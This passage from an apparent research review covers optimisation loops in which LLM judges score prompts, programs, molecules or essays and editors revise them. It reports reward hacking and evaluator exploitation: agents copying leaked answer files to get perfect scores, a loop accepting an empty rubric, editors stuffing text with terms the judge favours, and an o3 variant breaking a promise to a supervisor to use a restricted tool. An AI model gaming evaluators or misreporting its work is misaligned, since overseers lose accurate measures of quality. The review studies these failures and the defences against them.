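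On the shapes task, these mistakes led the judge to choose a prompt that was 59.8% accurate, while selecting from the same candidates with labels gave one that was 71.2% accurate. A stronger frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose correctly 87% of the time when the answers differed, and the search found better prompts with it as the judge. The weak judge needed to be better at the task, and a larger general-purpose model already was.

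The difference between tasks was even larger in *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026). A GPT-5 judge compares the outputs of two prompts and writes feedback, and an editor revises the losing prompt. The new prompt joins the pool whether or not it is better. Across nine reasoning tasks, accuracy averaged 87.5% when the judge could see the correct answers and 83.9% when it could not, but the gap was small on six of the nine.

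On a task about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, the judge without answers was right only 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct, and the average revision made the prompt about three to five points worse. With 50 labelled examples, the same judge was right 90% of the time and the average revision gained about 11 points. On a set of difficult formatting instructions, such as a minimum number of words, the judge was right in 82% of comparisons without any labels, and the average revision gained nearly 14 points. A frozen judge thus works well when it can check the requirements directly against the output, and badly when it would have to solve a problem that is hard for it.

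*PrefPO* also shows that upgrading the editor helped more than upgrading the judge, which also writes the feedback. With GPT-4o in both roles, 68.2% of the revised formatting prompts passed all 20 test runs. Upgrading only the editor to GPT-5 raised this by 11.5 percentage points, while upgrading only the judge raised it by 6.1. This fits the accuracy threshold for a gate, which is lower when more of the editor's proposals are real improvements.

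Elo ratings did not help in these experiments. The Elo version of PrefPO always compared the two highest-rated prompts and scored 81.1%, while the version that compared random pairs scored 82.4%. Singhal and colleagues think ratings based on so few verdicts contain too little information to rank the prompts.

### What pooling can and cannot repair

Pooling reduces the harm from random errors. If a judge is right 59% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 verdicts is right about 82% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 97%. A simple gate replaces its best prompt after one wrong verdict, but a pool keeps that prompt and its record, so later verdicts can return it to first place.

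Pooling judgments doesn't remove errors that the judge repeats, and neither does changing the order of the options. Wu and Liu's guarantee doesn't help, because their method finds the option that the judge prefers most consistently. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that Duel-Evolve will amplify a systematic bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. They expect this to be worst in creative writing, dialogue and summaries, where quality is partly a matter of taste. In the shapes task, the ranking failed to improve over many rounds, which is what would happen if the judge repeated its errors.

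Removing a repeated error requires changing how the judge reaches its verdicts, which can be done without training the model. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) break a request into small yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title, and a frozen judge checks each one. After three rounds, 95% of the answers to complex instructions met every requirement, up from 72% for a single attempt. Some of the gain may come from using a stronger model as the judge (GPT-4o) than as the editor (GPT-4.1 nano).

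Labelled examples can further improve a judge without changing its weights. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) tested this on programs that control an online shopping assistant. They used clothes-shopping tasks with known scores to improve the judge's instructions and the code around it. They then froze the judge and used it to guide the search for better programs on tasks for other products, with the scores hidden. The resulting programs succeeded completely on 50.6% of new tasks, compared with 37.2% when an untuned judge with a fixed rubric guided the search and 24.8% when the editor chose among its own programs. The tuned judge's lead over the fixed rubric was much smaller, at 34.2% against 32.6%, when the search began with a program already adapted to buying clothes.

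## How much the content of the explanation matters

Experimental results differ on how much harm a wrong explanation does. Lee and colleagues' loop lost its whole advantage when they attached explanations to the wrong molecules, but Melcer and colleagues found no significant loss when they gave a prompt optimiser wrong answers to learn from. Both results can be right, because the wrong feedback removed different information in each case, and because an editor has far more prior knowledge of writing prompts than of how a particular molecule will bind.

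### Molecules with the wrong explanations

Lee and colleagues ran their molecule search in three weakened forms. In the version without feedback, the model proposed molecules independently and the program kept the best. In the verdict-only version, the editor's only feedback was whether the newest molecule beat the previous one. The shuffled version kept the loop and the full text but swapped explanations between molecules, so the entry for one molecule might describe another's missing amine.

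| Protein | Full explanations | Verdict only | No feedback | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.623 | 5.863 | 6.190 | 6.604 |
| PGR | 9.615 | 8.779 | 8.619 | 8.385 |
| PPARA | 9.919 | 8.507 | 8.230 | 8.276 |
| PPARG | 10.187 | 7.998 | 8.633 | 6.780 |
| CDK2 | 9.803 | 9.439 | 8.300 | 8.793 |
| F2 | 9.300 | 8.420 | 8.793 | 7.993 |
| Average | 9.908 | 8.168 | 8.127 | 7.805 |

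Full explanations gave the best result on all six proteins. The full loop matched the best molecule in the DOCKSTRING database, while the weakened versions finished around the top tenth. A molecule at the 90th percentile of the database scores 7.920 on average, and one at the 99th percentile scores 8.680.

Shuffling corrupts only the explanations. The docking software still scores every molecule correctly, so the program still keeps the right ones. The experiment therefore tests bad explanations combined with correct scores, and it can't show what would happen if the scores were wrong. The result fits Proposition 1, in which poor explanations slow the search without stopping it, because a slow enough search will look stuck after 1,000 steps.

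Lee and colleagues also conclude that shuffled explanations are worse than none, which would mean that wrong advice does harm. The evidence for this is weak. Shuffled explanations scored lower than no feedback on three proteins and higher on the other three, and without PPARG the two averages are almost identical, at 8.01 and 8.03. Repeated runs of these versions typically varied by half a point or more. In the full results, the same score and standard deviation, 8.793 and 0.921, also appear for both no feedback on F2 and shuffled explanations on CDK2, which may be a copying error.

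Lee and colleagues attribute the 1.74-point gap between full feedback and verdicts alone to the written explanations, but the full record for each molecule also includes its numerical score, which the verdict-only editor never saw. Scores can support a good search without explanations. GP-BO, a statistical method that learns from scores and molecular structure without written feedback, averaged 9.463. Nearly half of the 1.74 points comes from a single protein, ADRB1, and on CDK2 the gap is only 0.36, well within the variation between runs.

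The explanations influence the editor. In 400 comparisons, Lee and colleagues showed a language model a new molecule along with its true feedback and a scrambled version, and asked which one the molecule followed more closely. The model picked the true feedback 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An editor that follows its feedback will also follow false feedback, which would explain why shuffling removes the benefit.

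But accurate explanations weren't enough by themselves. TextGrad, which always revises the latest molecule, received real comments on each one and still scored lower on average than the version with no feedback.

### Partly shuffled explanations

Lee and colleagues also shuffled only some of the explanations, on three of the proteins.

| Protein | None shuffled | 25% shuffled | 50% shuffled | All shuffled |
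|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.62 | 9.28 | 10.21 | 6.60 |
| PGR | 9.62 | 9.14 | 8.92 | 8.39 |
| PPARG | 10.19 | 8.16 | 8.75 | 6.78 |

Performance doesn't fall steadily as more explanations are shuffled, although the paper describes the pattern as graceful degradation. On ADRB1 and PPARG, the loop did worse with a quarter of the explanations shuffled than with half. More noise should not help, so these differences probably reflect chance variation between runs. The paper gives no error margins to show how large that variation is.

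They also write that with 50% noise the loop still beats the 99.9th percentile of the database on ADRB1 and PGR, but this is wrong by their own figures. On ADRB1 the loop scored 10.21, which only equals the 99.9th percentile (10.209) after rounding. On PGR it scored 8.92, which is below the 99.9th percentile (9.260) but still above the 99th (8.703).

The proteins also differ too much to support a general rule about how much noise is tolerable. On ADRB1, when half of the explanations were wrong, the loop kept about 90% of the advantage that fully correct explanations had over fully shuffled ones. On PPARG, shuffling a quarter of the explanations lowered the score below the 8.633 that the model reached with no feedback. The fully shuffled runs came last on every protein, which supports the weaker conclusion that some correct explanations are better than none.

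### Prompts optimised on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues set out to test whether written feedback behaves like a gradient. Let θ be the prompt, ŷ the answer that a model gives with it, and L the evaluation of that answer. In calculus, the chain rule links the evaluation to the prompt:

∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) · (∂L/∂ŷ)

Methods based on the analogy replace each part with a request to a language model. One request is for advice on how the answer should change to earn a better evaluation, which stands in for ∂L/∂ŷ. Another is for advice on how the prompt should change to produce such answers, which stands in for ∂L/∂θ. The last is for a new prompt that applies the advice. The basic text version has no equivalent of the step size, which controls how far each update goes in gradient descent.

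If the analogy held, wrong answers in the evaluation would lead the prompt in the wrong direction, just as a neural network trained on wrong labels learns the errors. The experiments tested this with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of problems: GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (problems with made-up mathematical operators). The program ran for ten rounds with three training questions each, and the editor received the question, the model's answer and the supposedly correct answer.

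In the corrupted runs, that last item was a wrong answer, which stayed the same for each question throughout. The program gave the next option in the list for GPQA, generated a random answer for Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 for arithmetic. In most runs, the new prompt always replaced the old one. In others, which Melcer and colleagues call validated, the program wrote three candidates per round and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 separate questions. They ran 30 trials of each unvalidated setting and five of each validated one.

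None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant loss from wrong answers. The lowest p-value was about 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Leaving the answers out hurt performance, but only on Web of Lies without validation.

These tests could easily have missed a moderate loss. If wrong answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect, each unvalidated comparison had a 79% chance of detecting it and each validated comparison only 12%. The experiments therefore make a large loss across all unvalidated runs unlikely, but they don't show that wrong answers are harmless, and they provide almost no evidence about validated runs.

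Two longer tests give more direct evidence against the gradient analogy, though each had only five trials per dataset. A neural network trained repeatedly on the same small dataset fits it more and more closely. But prompts trained on correct answers did no better on their training questions after 100 rounds than after ten, and prompts trained on wrong answers never learned to reproduce them. This means the editor isn't taking the answers to particular questions from the feedback.

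Imitating the chain rule with a sequence of three requests brought no consistent benefit either. Replacing the three requests with one made a significant difference in only one comparison, lowering accuracy on Web of Lies without validation.

Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that optimisation mostly adds general advice. The optimised prompts include instructions to reason step by step, to keep answers short enough to avoid the length limit, or not to give up and answer "unknown". A model can write much of this without feedback. Asking it to improve the prompt, with no examples, raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. The examples were still of some use, because feedback on them gave higher accuracy than this on Multistep Arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies.

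One exploratory result fits the distinction between explanations and verdicts. When the training answers were already wrong, making the validation answers wrong too lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic. The validation answers control the gate, and this was the only case in the study where wrong labels did detectable harm. The evidence is weak, with five trials per setting and a p-value of 0.024 against a significance threshold of 0.025.

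In a follow-up on Web of Lies, choosing among five new prompts per round was significantly better than accepting every prompt, but checking a single new prompt was not. On this task, the validation gate seems to have helped mainly by giving the editor more chances to write a good prompt, and less by blocking bad ones.

### A false statement that raised the score

Wrong feedback helped most clearly in another version of the experiment, in which the editor never saw the correct answers. A language model critic wrote the evaluation, and the answers served only to improve the critic's prompt.

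In Web of Lies, the model has to say whether each of three characters tells the truth. In rare cases the puzzle doesn't determine the answer and the right response is "unknown", but Claude gave that response far too often. In one round it answered "unknown" for all three characters. The critic gave it a score of zero and said that all three were telling the truth, which was false because the puzzle didn't determine the status of one of them.

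The editor turned the false statement into a rule, and a later version of the prompt includes the sentence "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That prompt was among the best in the study. To find out why, Melcer and colleagues removed each of its eight sections in turn and also tested each one alone. Only the section discouraging the answer "unknown" mattered to its performance.

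Because "unknown" was sometimes the correct answer, editors that saw the correct answers wrote softer advice, such as to try several approaches first. Claude often followed this advice only partly, giving up early and answering "unknown". The accurate advice therefore scored lower than the false rule.

The critic's statement was false, but the change it suggested, fewer answers of "unknown", would raise the score. In the terms of Proposition 1, it had a positive α. For the search, an explanation is good if it leads to a better artifact, whether or not it is true. But a model that follows the rule will get every truly undecidable puzzle wrong, so the prompt could do worse than the original on a test with many of them.

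### General advice and particular facts

The most natural way to reconcile the two sets of results is that wrong feedback does little harm when the gains come from general advice the editor could supply without it, but much harm when they depend on facts about the particular artifact. Careful reasoning helps with logic puzzles, and Claude can apply it even if the feedback contains a wrong answer. But an editor can't work out from general knowledge how tightly a new molecule will dock, so it can't compensate if the record gives another molecule's properties.

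The effect also depends on how the feedback is corrupted. A shuffled explanation replaces almost everything the editor needs to know about a molecule, but a wrong answer to a GPQA question still shows what form an answer should take, because it is one of the listed letters, and it leaves the question and the model's reasoning intact. This may also explain why missing answers hurt performance on Web of Lies when wrong ones did not. If most of the made-up answers were definite, the editor could still have learned from them that "unknown" was usually wrong, though Melcer and colleagues didn't test this.

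A study of what prompt optimisation changes supports part of this account. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve a prompt for competition mathematics, and the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 problems. They then examined the 18 problems that the model got wrong with the old prompt and right with the new one. With the old prompt, the model had run out of space before answering 12 of them. Its answers to the other six were mathematically correct but in the wrong format, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty reasoning. An editor would have to learn some of these format rules from feedback, because they are conventions of the scoring program, but it could learn them even from a wrong answer in the right format.

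Some optimised prompts are more specific. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between training a model and improving its prompt with GEPA, and describes the resulting prompts as checklists drawn from the model's specific mistakes. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026), the prompt gives advice on categories of errors that the model made. Shortening this advice lowered performance by about two percentage points, more than any other change tested.

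Specific facts matter more when the artifact is a program with many parts. *MoMHa* (2026) optimises the code that surrounds a language model and controls its calls. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% when the editor saw only scores, 34.9% when it saw scores and a written summary, and 57.0% when it saw full records of each run. Adding the summary lowered accuracy, probably because it hid which call had failed, so the editor rewrote large parts of the program instead of fixing the fault. In *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026), removing diagnostic feedback from a search for programs lowered results by 11% to 31% on four problems and brought them close to those of random selection.

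The same pattern appears when a model revises a single answer. *RefineBench* (2025) grades answers against a checklist. Over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 29.5% to only 31.3% when it had to find its own faults, but to 75.8% when it received the checklist. When models received half the items, they fixed most of those and did poorly on the rest. This test favours explicit feedback because the feedback and the grade come from the same list, but it shows that a model can fail to notice a fault that it is able to correct.

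A placebo is the best way to separate the effect of feedback's content from the effect of receiving any feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) compared five ways to repair programs written by small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It tested them on 290 combinations of problem and model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each method then had four more attempts. The table leaves out one method, which gave the model only the facts from running the tests, without the failed code.

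| What the model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The failed code | 8 |
| The failed code and generic advice | 11 |
| The failed code and facts from running the tests | 26 |
| The original task only, for a fresh start | 26 |

The generic advice had the same layout and number of points as the facts, so the difference between 11 and 26 suggests that the content matters. But the facts only made up for the harm done by showing the model its own failed code, and a fresh start worked equally well. In a second, smaller sample, generic advice did better than the facts, so even the benefit of the content is uncertain. Larger models may make better use of the facts.

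Feedback without useful content can sometimes help. *iFlip* (2026) has a model edit a text until a classifier assigns it a different label. Random feedback gave better results than none on three of four tasks, raising the success rate on one of them from 50.8% to 67.2%. Because the classifier checks each attempt, a prompt to try something else can help even if the reason given for it is meaningless.

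Only parts of this account have direct support. The molecule experiment tested wrong explanations paired with correct scores, and the prompt experiments tested wrong answers on three tasks. Rewriting a prompt without examples improved it, which shows that editors have useful general knowledge. But it is an inference that this knowledge explains the difference between molecules and prompts. The two studies also differ in the editor, the type of artifact, the kind of corruption and the number of rounds (1,000 in one and ten in the other). Neither study ran a direct test, which would keep all of these the same and corrupt the general advice and the particular facts separately.

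### Correct feedback that doesn't help

The value of a correct explanation also depends on whether the editor can use it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received high-quality feedback on reasoning problems over several rounds, but their accuracy still levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible, for reasons that remain unclear.

Feedback from real users gives mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), new answers written with access to a user's complaint were no better than answers written from scratch, winning 48% of comparisons when the evaluator could see the complaint and 19% when it could not. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a modest benefit on difficult requests, where feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 48.5% to 54.7%.

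An accurate account of a few mistakes can make a prompt worse if the editor turns it into a general rule. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, which edits a page of written advice for a model. On questions that draw on several documents, SkillOpt added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This matched the expected answers to a few of the examples used for selection. The score on the selection examples rose by 0.8 points, but the score on 500 new questions fell by 6.2 points.

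In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of over-specialisation in TextGrad. In one example, a prompt's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9% after feedback on a question that the model had answered wrongly. Further rounds of feedback on mistakes then filled the prompt with special rules. By the twelfth round, it had more than 1,000 tokens and its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%.

Feedback on a question that the model had answered correctly was far worse, lowering the original prompt's accuracy from 74.1% to 38.5% in a single step. With nothing to correct, the critic suggested changes that the prompt didn't need.

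STEVE therefore collects feedback only from mistakes, and its gate checks that a new prompt doesn't spoil what already worked. In round t, the gate calculates

improvement − (1.5 + 0.1t) × regression.

Improvement is the gain in accuracy on four failed questions, and regression is the loss in accuracy on 20 questions that the model could answer with the original prompt. A candidate prompt's score is its improvement minus a weight times its regression. The best of three candidates replaces the current prompt if its score is above zero. Suppose that candidate fixes one of the four failures and breaks two of the 20 other answers. In round 0 the weight is 1.5, so the score is 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 and the candidate replaces the current prompt. By round 11 the weight has grown to 2.6, so a candidate with the same improvement and regression scores −0.01 and is rejected.

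| Version | Grade-school maths | Yes/no questions | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback from correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback from all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback from mistakes, no check for regression | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Full STEVE | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Over a full run, feedback from correct answers made little difference. The third row may overstate the value of choosing the right examples, because its scores are identical to those that Xu and colleagues report for ordinary TextGrad, which also lacks STEVE's gate. The test sets have at most 100 questions, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Changing the number of regression questions from 20 to 5 or 40 lowered the counting score to 92.0 or 91.0, which suggests that the full method's lead is partly due to luck or careful tuning. Finer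 choices about which mistakes to show the editor add less. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which replaces one example in each batch with a better-chosen one, gained about one point over replacing it at random.

STEVE's results seem to conflict with those of Melcer and colleagues, who found no significant loss from wrong labels, even though these must often have led the editor to criticise correct answers. The model that follows the prompt may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo in these tests, which is older and weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may be more easily confused by unnecessary instructions. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, STEVE still beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard symbolic tasks, but by only 0.1 points on mathematics and 0.5 on programming.

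## What happens when the search exploits the evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator can be right on average and still mislead a search. The search keeps the artifacts with the highest ratings, and a rating can be high because the artifact is good or because the evaluator overrated it. Suppose an editor writes 100 drafts of equal quality, and an evaluator scores them with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winning draft's score will be about 2.5 points too high, even though that draft is no better than the others.

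If the drafts do differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, the real share of the gain is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the drafts' true quality and the evaluator's errors each have a variance of one, half of the gain in score is real. The top-ranked of 100 drafts then scores about 3.5 points above average but is only about 1.8 points better.

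Random errors of this kind waste effort without reversing progress, since a higher score still means higher expected quality. A constant error in the scores, unlike a constant bias in the suggested changes, does no harm, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). Quality falls when the errors grow as the search moves away from familiar cases. Suppose longer answers were always better in an evaluator's training examples. A search can then produce answers far longer than any of those examples, and the evaluator will keep rewarding extra length that no longer helps. This is called over-optimisation, which means searching so hard against an imperfect evaluator that its score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

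*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how far average agreement can differ from useful selection. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection. Much of the agreement came from recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs had tied scores. In a separate test on pairs of answers, comparing the two directly raised the share of the improvement captured from 21% to 61%, so a gate that compares answers head to head avoids part of this problem.

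### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with reward models, which are trained to score answers according to people's preferences. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled with those scores, and used the smaller models as evaluators to pick the best of n answers from a language model.

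A larger n means stronger selection. The KL divergence measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model normally writes, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the evaluator's errors reduce it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The curve below uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

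| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The evaluator's score keeps rising throughout the search. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from searches over up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger evaluators had a smaller β, so the search could go further before true quality fell. More training data also helped, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When reinforcement learning changed the model's weights instead, true quality followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

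*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the sampling experiment with newer models and varied the amount of training data. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is the KL divergence. The gain stops growing when K reaches about log M, so the search should stop there. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 30%.

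These curves describe sampling and weight training, and nobody has measured an equivalent curve for optimising text with written feedback. The number of rounds is a poor substitute for KL divergence because, as Wahi notes, one added line can greatly change a prompt's effect while a long addition can change little. Explanations may also speed up over-optimisation, since the editor can learn from them what the evaluator rewards, whereas best-of-n sampling exposes the evaluator's weaknesses only by chance.

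### Over-optimisation in text loops

An early experiment with essays showed that a text loop can exploit its judge without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model, acting as both judge and author, scored each essay against a rubric, wrote feedback and revised the essay. It repeated this for five rounds, with no step to reject worse drafts. Three human raters scored every version with the same rubric.

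With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled, then fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores were still rising at the end.

The amount of history given to each role also affected the scores. When GPT-3.5 was given the same number of earlier rounds as judge and as author, its scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the two roles were given different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A fresh GPT-3.5 judge given one essay at a time also produced scores close to the human raters' scores. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

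Both models are several generations old, but newer ones can fail in a similar way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running them. Picking the program it rated highest of the 16, instead of a random one, raised its approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

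Zhou also trained models on their own verdicts. In primary-school mathematics, the share of its own answers that a model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. This gap is unusually large because the setup kept the model from reasoning before it answered. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason, it got 84% right at the start, and the gap was only about nine points. Duel-Evolve may have succeeded with a small model judging its own mathematics because that model could already solve many of the problems and compared answers in pairs instead of approving them one at a time.

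*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer's account of prompt optimisation for legal and code review, describes the cases closest to Feedback Descent. In one loop, a judge checked whether an agent explained contract faults as human reviewers did. The judge favoured certain terms, and the editor added a standard opening full of them to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults. The two percentages probably cover different sets of cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both, and these test sets had at most 19.

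In another case, a data error had marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This change made the agent worse at its job, whereas the false rule against answering "unknown" had at least raised a correctly measured score. An early prototype rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its code ratings closer to reference ratings, and one new version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the program filled in 3 out of 5 every time. That happened to be closer to the typical reference rating, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the empty rubric.

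Wahi's examples lack controlled comparisons, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Some loops seem to avoid them. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system revised 30 scientific papers in response to an AI reviewer, whose average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. Scores from a separate AI reviewer showed the same upward trend. The 6.53 is somewhat inflated because it averages the best revision of each paper. The two reviewers may also share preferences.

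In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave revised papers higher scores, and a human check of 22 papers before and after revision was consistent with those scores. But the AI reviewers tended to mark down papers about risks and limitations, including some that human reviewers had rated highly enough for a leading conference to accept. A long search against such a reviewer might produce papers that hide their limitations.

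### When correct verdicts cover too few cases

A search can also exploit an evaluator that judges every case correctly, if it checks too few cases. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompt of a GPT-5.5 agent on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where programs check whether the agent has completed a command-line job. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after optimisation on 12 tasks, and to 195 after a further round that added 10 more.

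Much of the added text applied to single tasks and is of little use to an agent facing a different one. The prompt named five tasks and gave exact file paths, error messages and expected outputs. For a task about setting up a web server, it gave the usual location of the page that the test requests.

The effect on performance is less clear. Each task had two runs, and the 103-line prompt raised the pass rate on the original 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, or two more successes in 24 runs. On all 22 tasks, before GEPA had worked on the new ones, it scored 54.5% against 56.8% for the original prompt, a difference of one run in 44. By subtraction, the longer prompt succeeded in seven of the 20 runs on the ten new tasks and the original in ten. That gap could easily be chance, so the text of the prompt is better evidence of memorisation than the scores are.

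The best method in the comparison, RELAI-VCL, has a regression check, much like STEVE's gate, that rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. It scored 72.7% on all 22 tasks before working on the new ones and 77.3% afterwards, while GEPA's final score was 72.7%. Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. Their method could also change the agent's code and tools, while GEPA could change only its prompt, so the regression check may not explain the whole lead.

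### Editors trained to please a grader

A model used as an editor may be more likely to exploit the evaluator because of how it was trained. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

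In one test, o3 promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewards.

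The experiment didn't involve a text loop, and models released to the public also get safety training. Still, an editor in such a loop reads the evaluator's preferences in every round, so an editor with this tendency would have plenty of information to act on. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might stop holding once models could actively manipulate an evaluator.

### Defences and their limits

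Keeping some test cases out of the optimisation can reveal whether a prompt has been overfitted to its examples. In the largest of Wahi's test sets, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is encouraging, but it represents only two cases. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

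Held-out cases also don't expose a judge's mistakes if the same judge scores them. An opening full of terms the judge scores highly would raise the score on new contracts as much as on old ones. Zhou's experiments revealed the problem because they measured the true result with an answer key or program tests that the judge had no access to. If a loop repeatedly uses held-out results to choose between versions, those cases become part of what it optimises for.

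Wahi accidentally found another useful check. One of 47 contract cases had a faulty answer key that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent would do this, so a perfect score was a sign of cheating. The agents that scored 47 out of 47 had found the stored answers and copied them. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. An impossible case can expose leaked answers, but it wouldn't detect an agent that had only learned which phrases the judge rewards.

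Simple rules can also block some bad changes before a judge sees them. In about 50 rounds, Wahi's loops logged 13 rejections or reversals, including six after the pass rate fell. Such rules can catch a missing rubric or a prompt that tells the agent to read forbidden files, but they can't check whether an explanation is sound.

Using a judge from another model family helps less than one might expect, because judges from different families accept many of the same wrong answers. Zhou showed the wrong answers from the mathematics experiment to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. Training against the Qwen judge alone raised the share of wrong answers this panel accepted from 44% to 55%. After that training, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Training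 against the whole panel raised the share more, from 41% to 73%.

These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, but larger ones seem to share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with classifier-like judges that return probabilities without text. Both kinds were mostly wrong on the same cases, and more capable models from the same companies repeated the errors. Passing uncertain cases to a second judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

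Changing how the judge works was more effective in Zhou's tests. A judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. This works if the judge can solve the problem, as it did here 97% of the time. On the programming problems, the same rule reduced an eight-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 points to 23, but it made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that either match or don't, so it doesn't work for essays or drawings.

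Better instructions may not make a judge more accurate. Wahi revised the rubric of a code-quality judge four times, and its exact agreement with reference ratings never rose above the original 46.3%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, or three more matches out of 54. Most of the reference ratings came from another model, so the true improvement is uncertain.

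Separate contexts for the judge and the editor are easy to set up, and the essay experiment supports using them. However, the evidence covers only GPT-3.5, and a gap that isn't statistically significant with 23 essays may still exist. A fresh context also doesn't protect against mistakes that look convincing by themselves. Zhou's judges saw only the problem and the proposed answer, and the search still exploited their mistakes.

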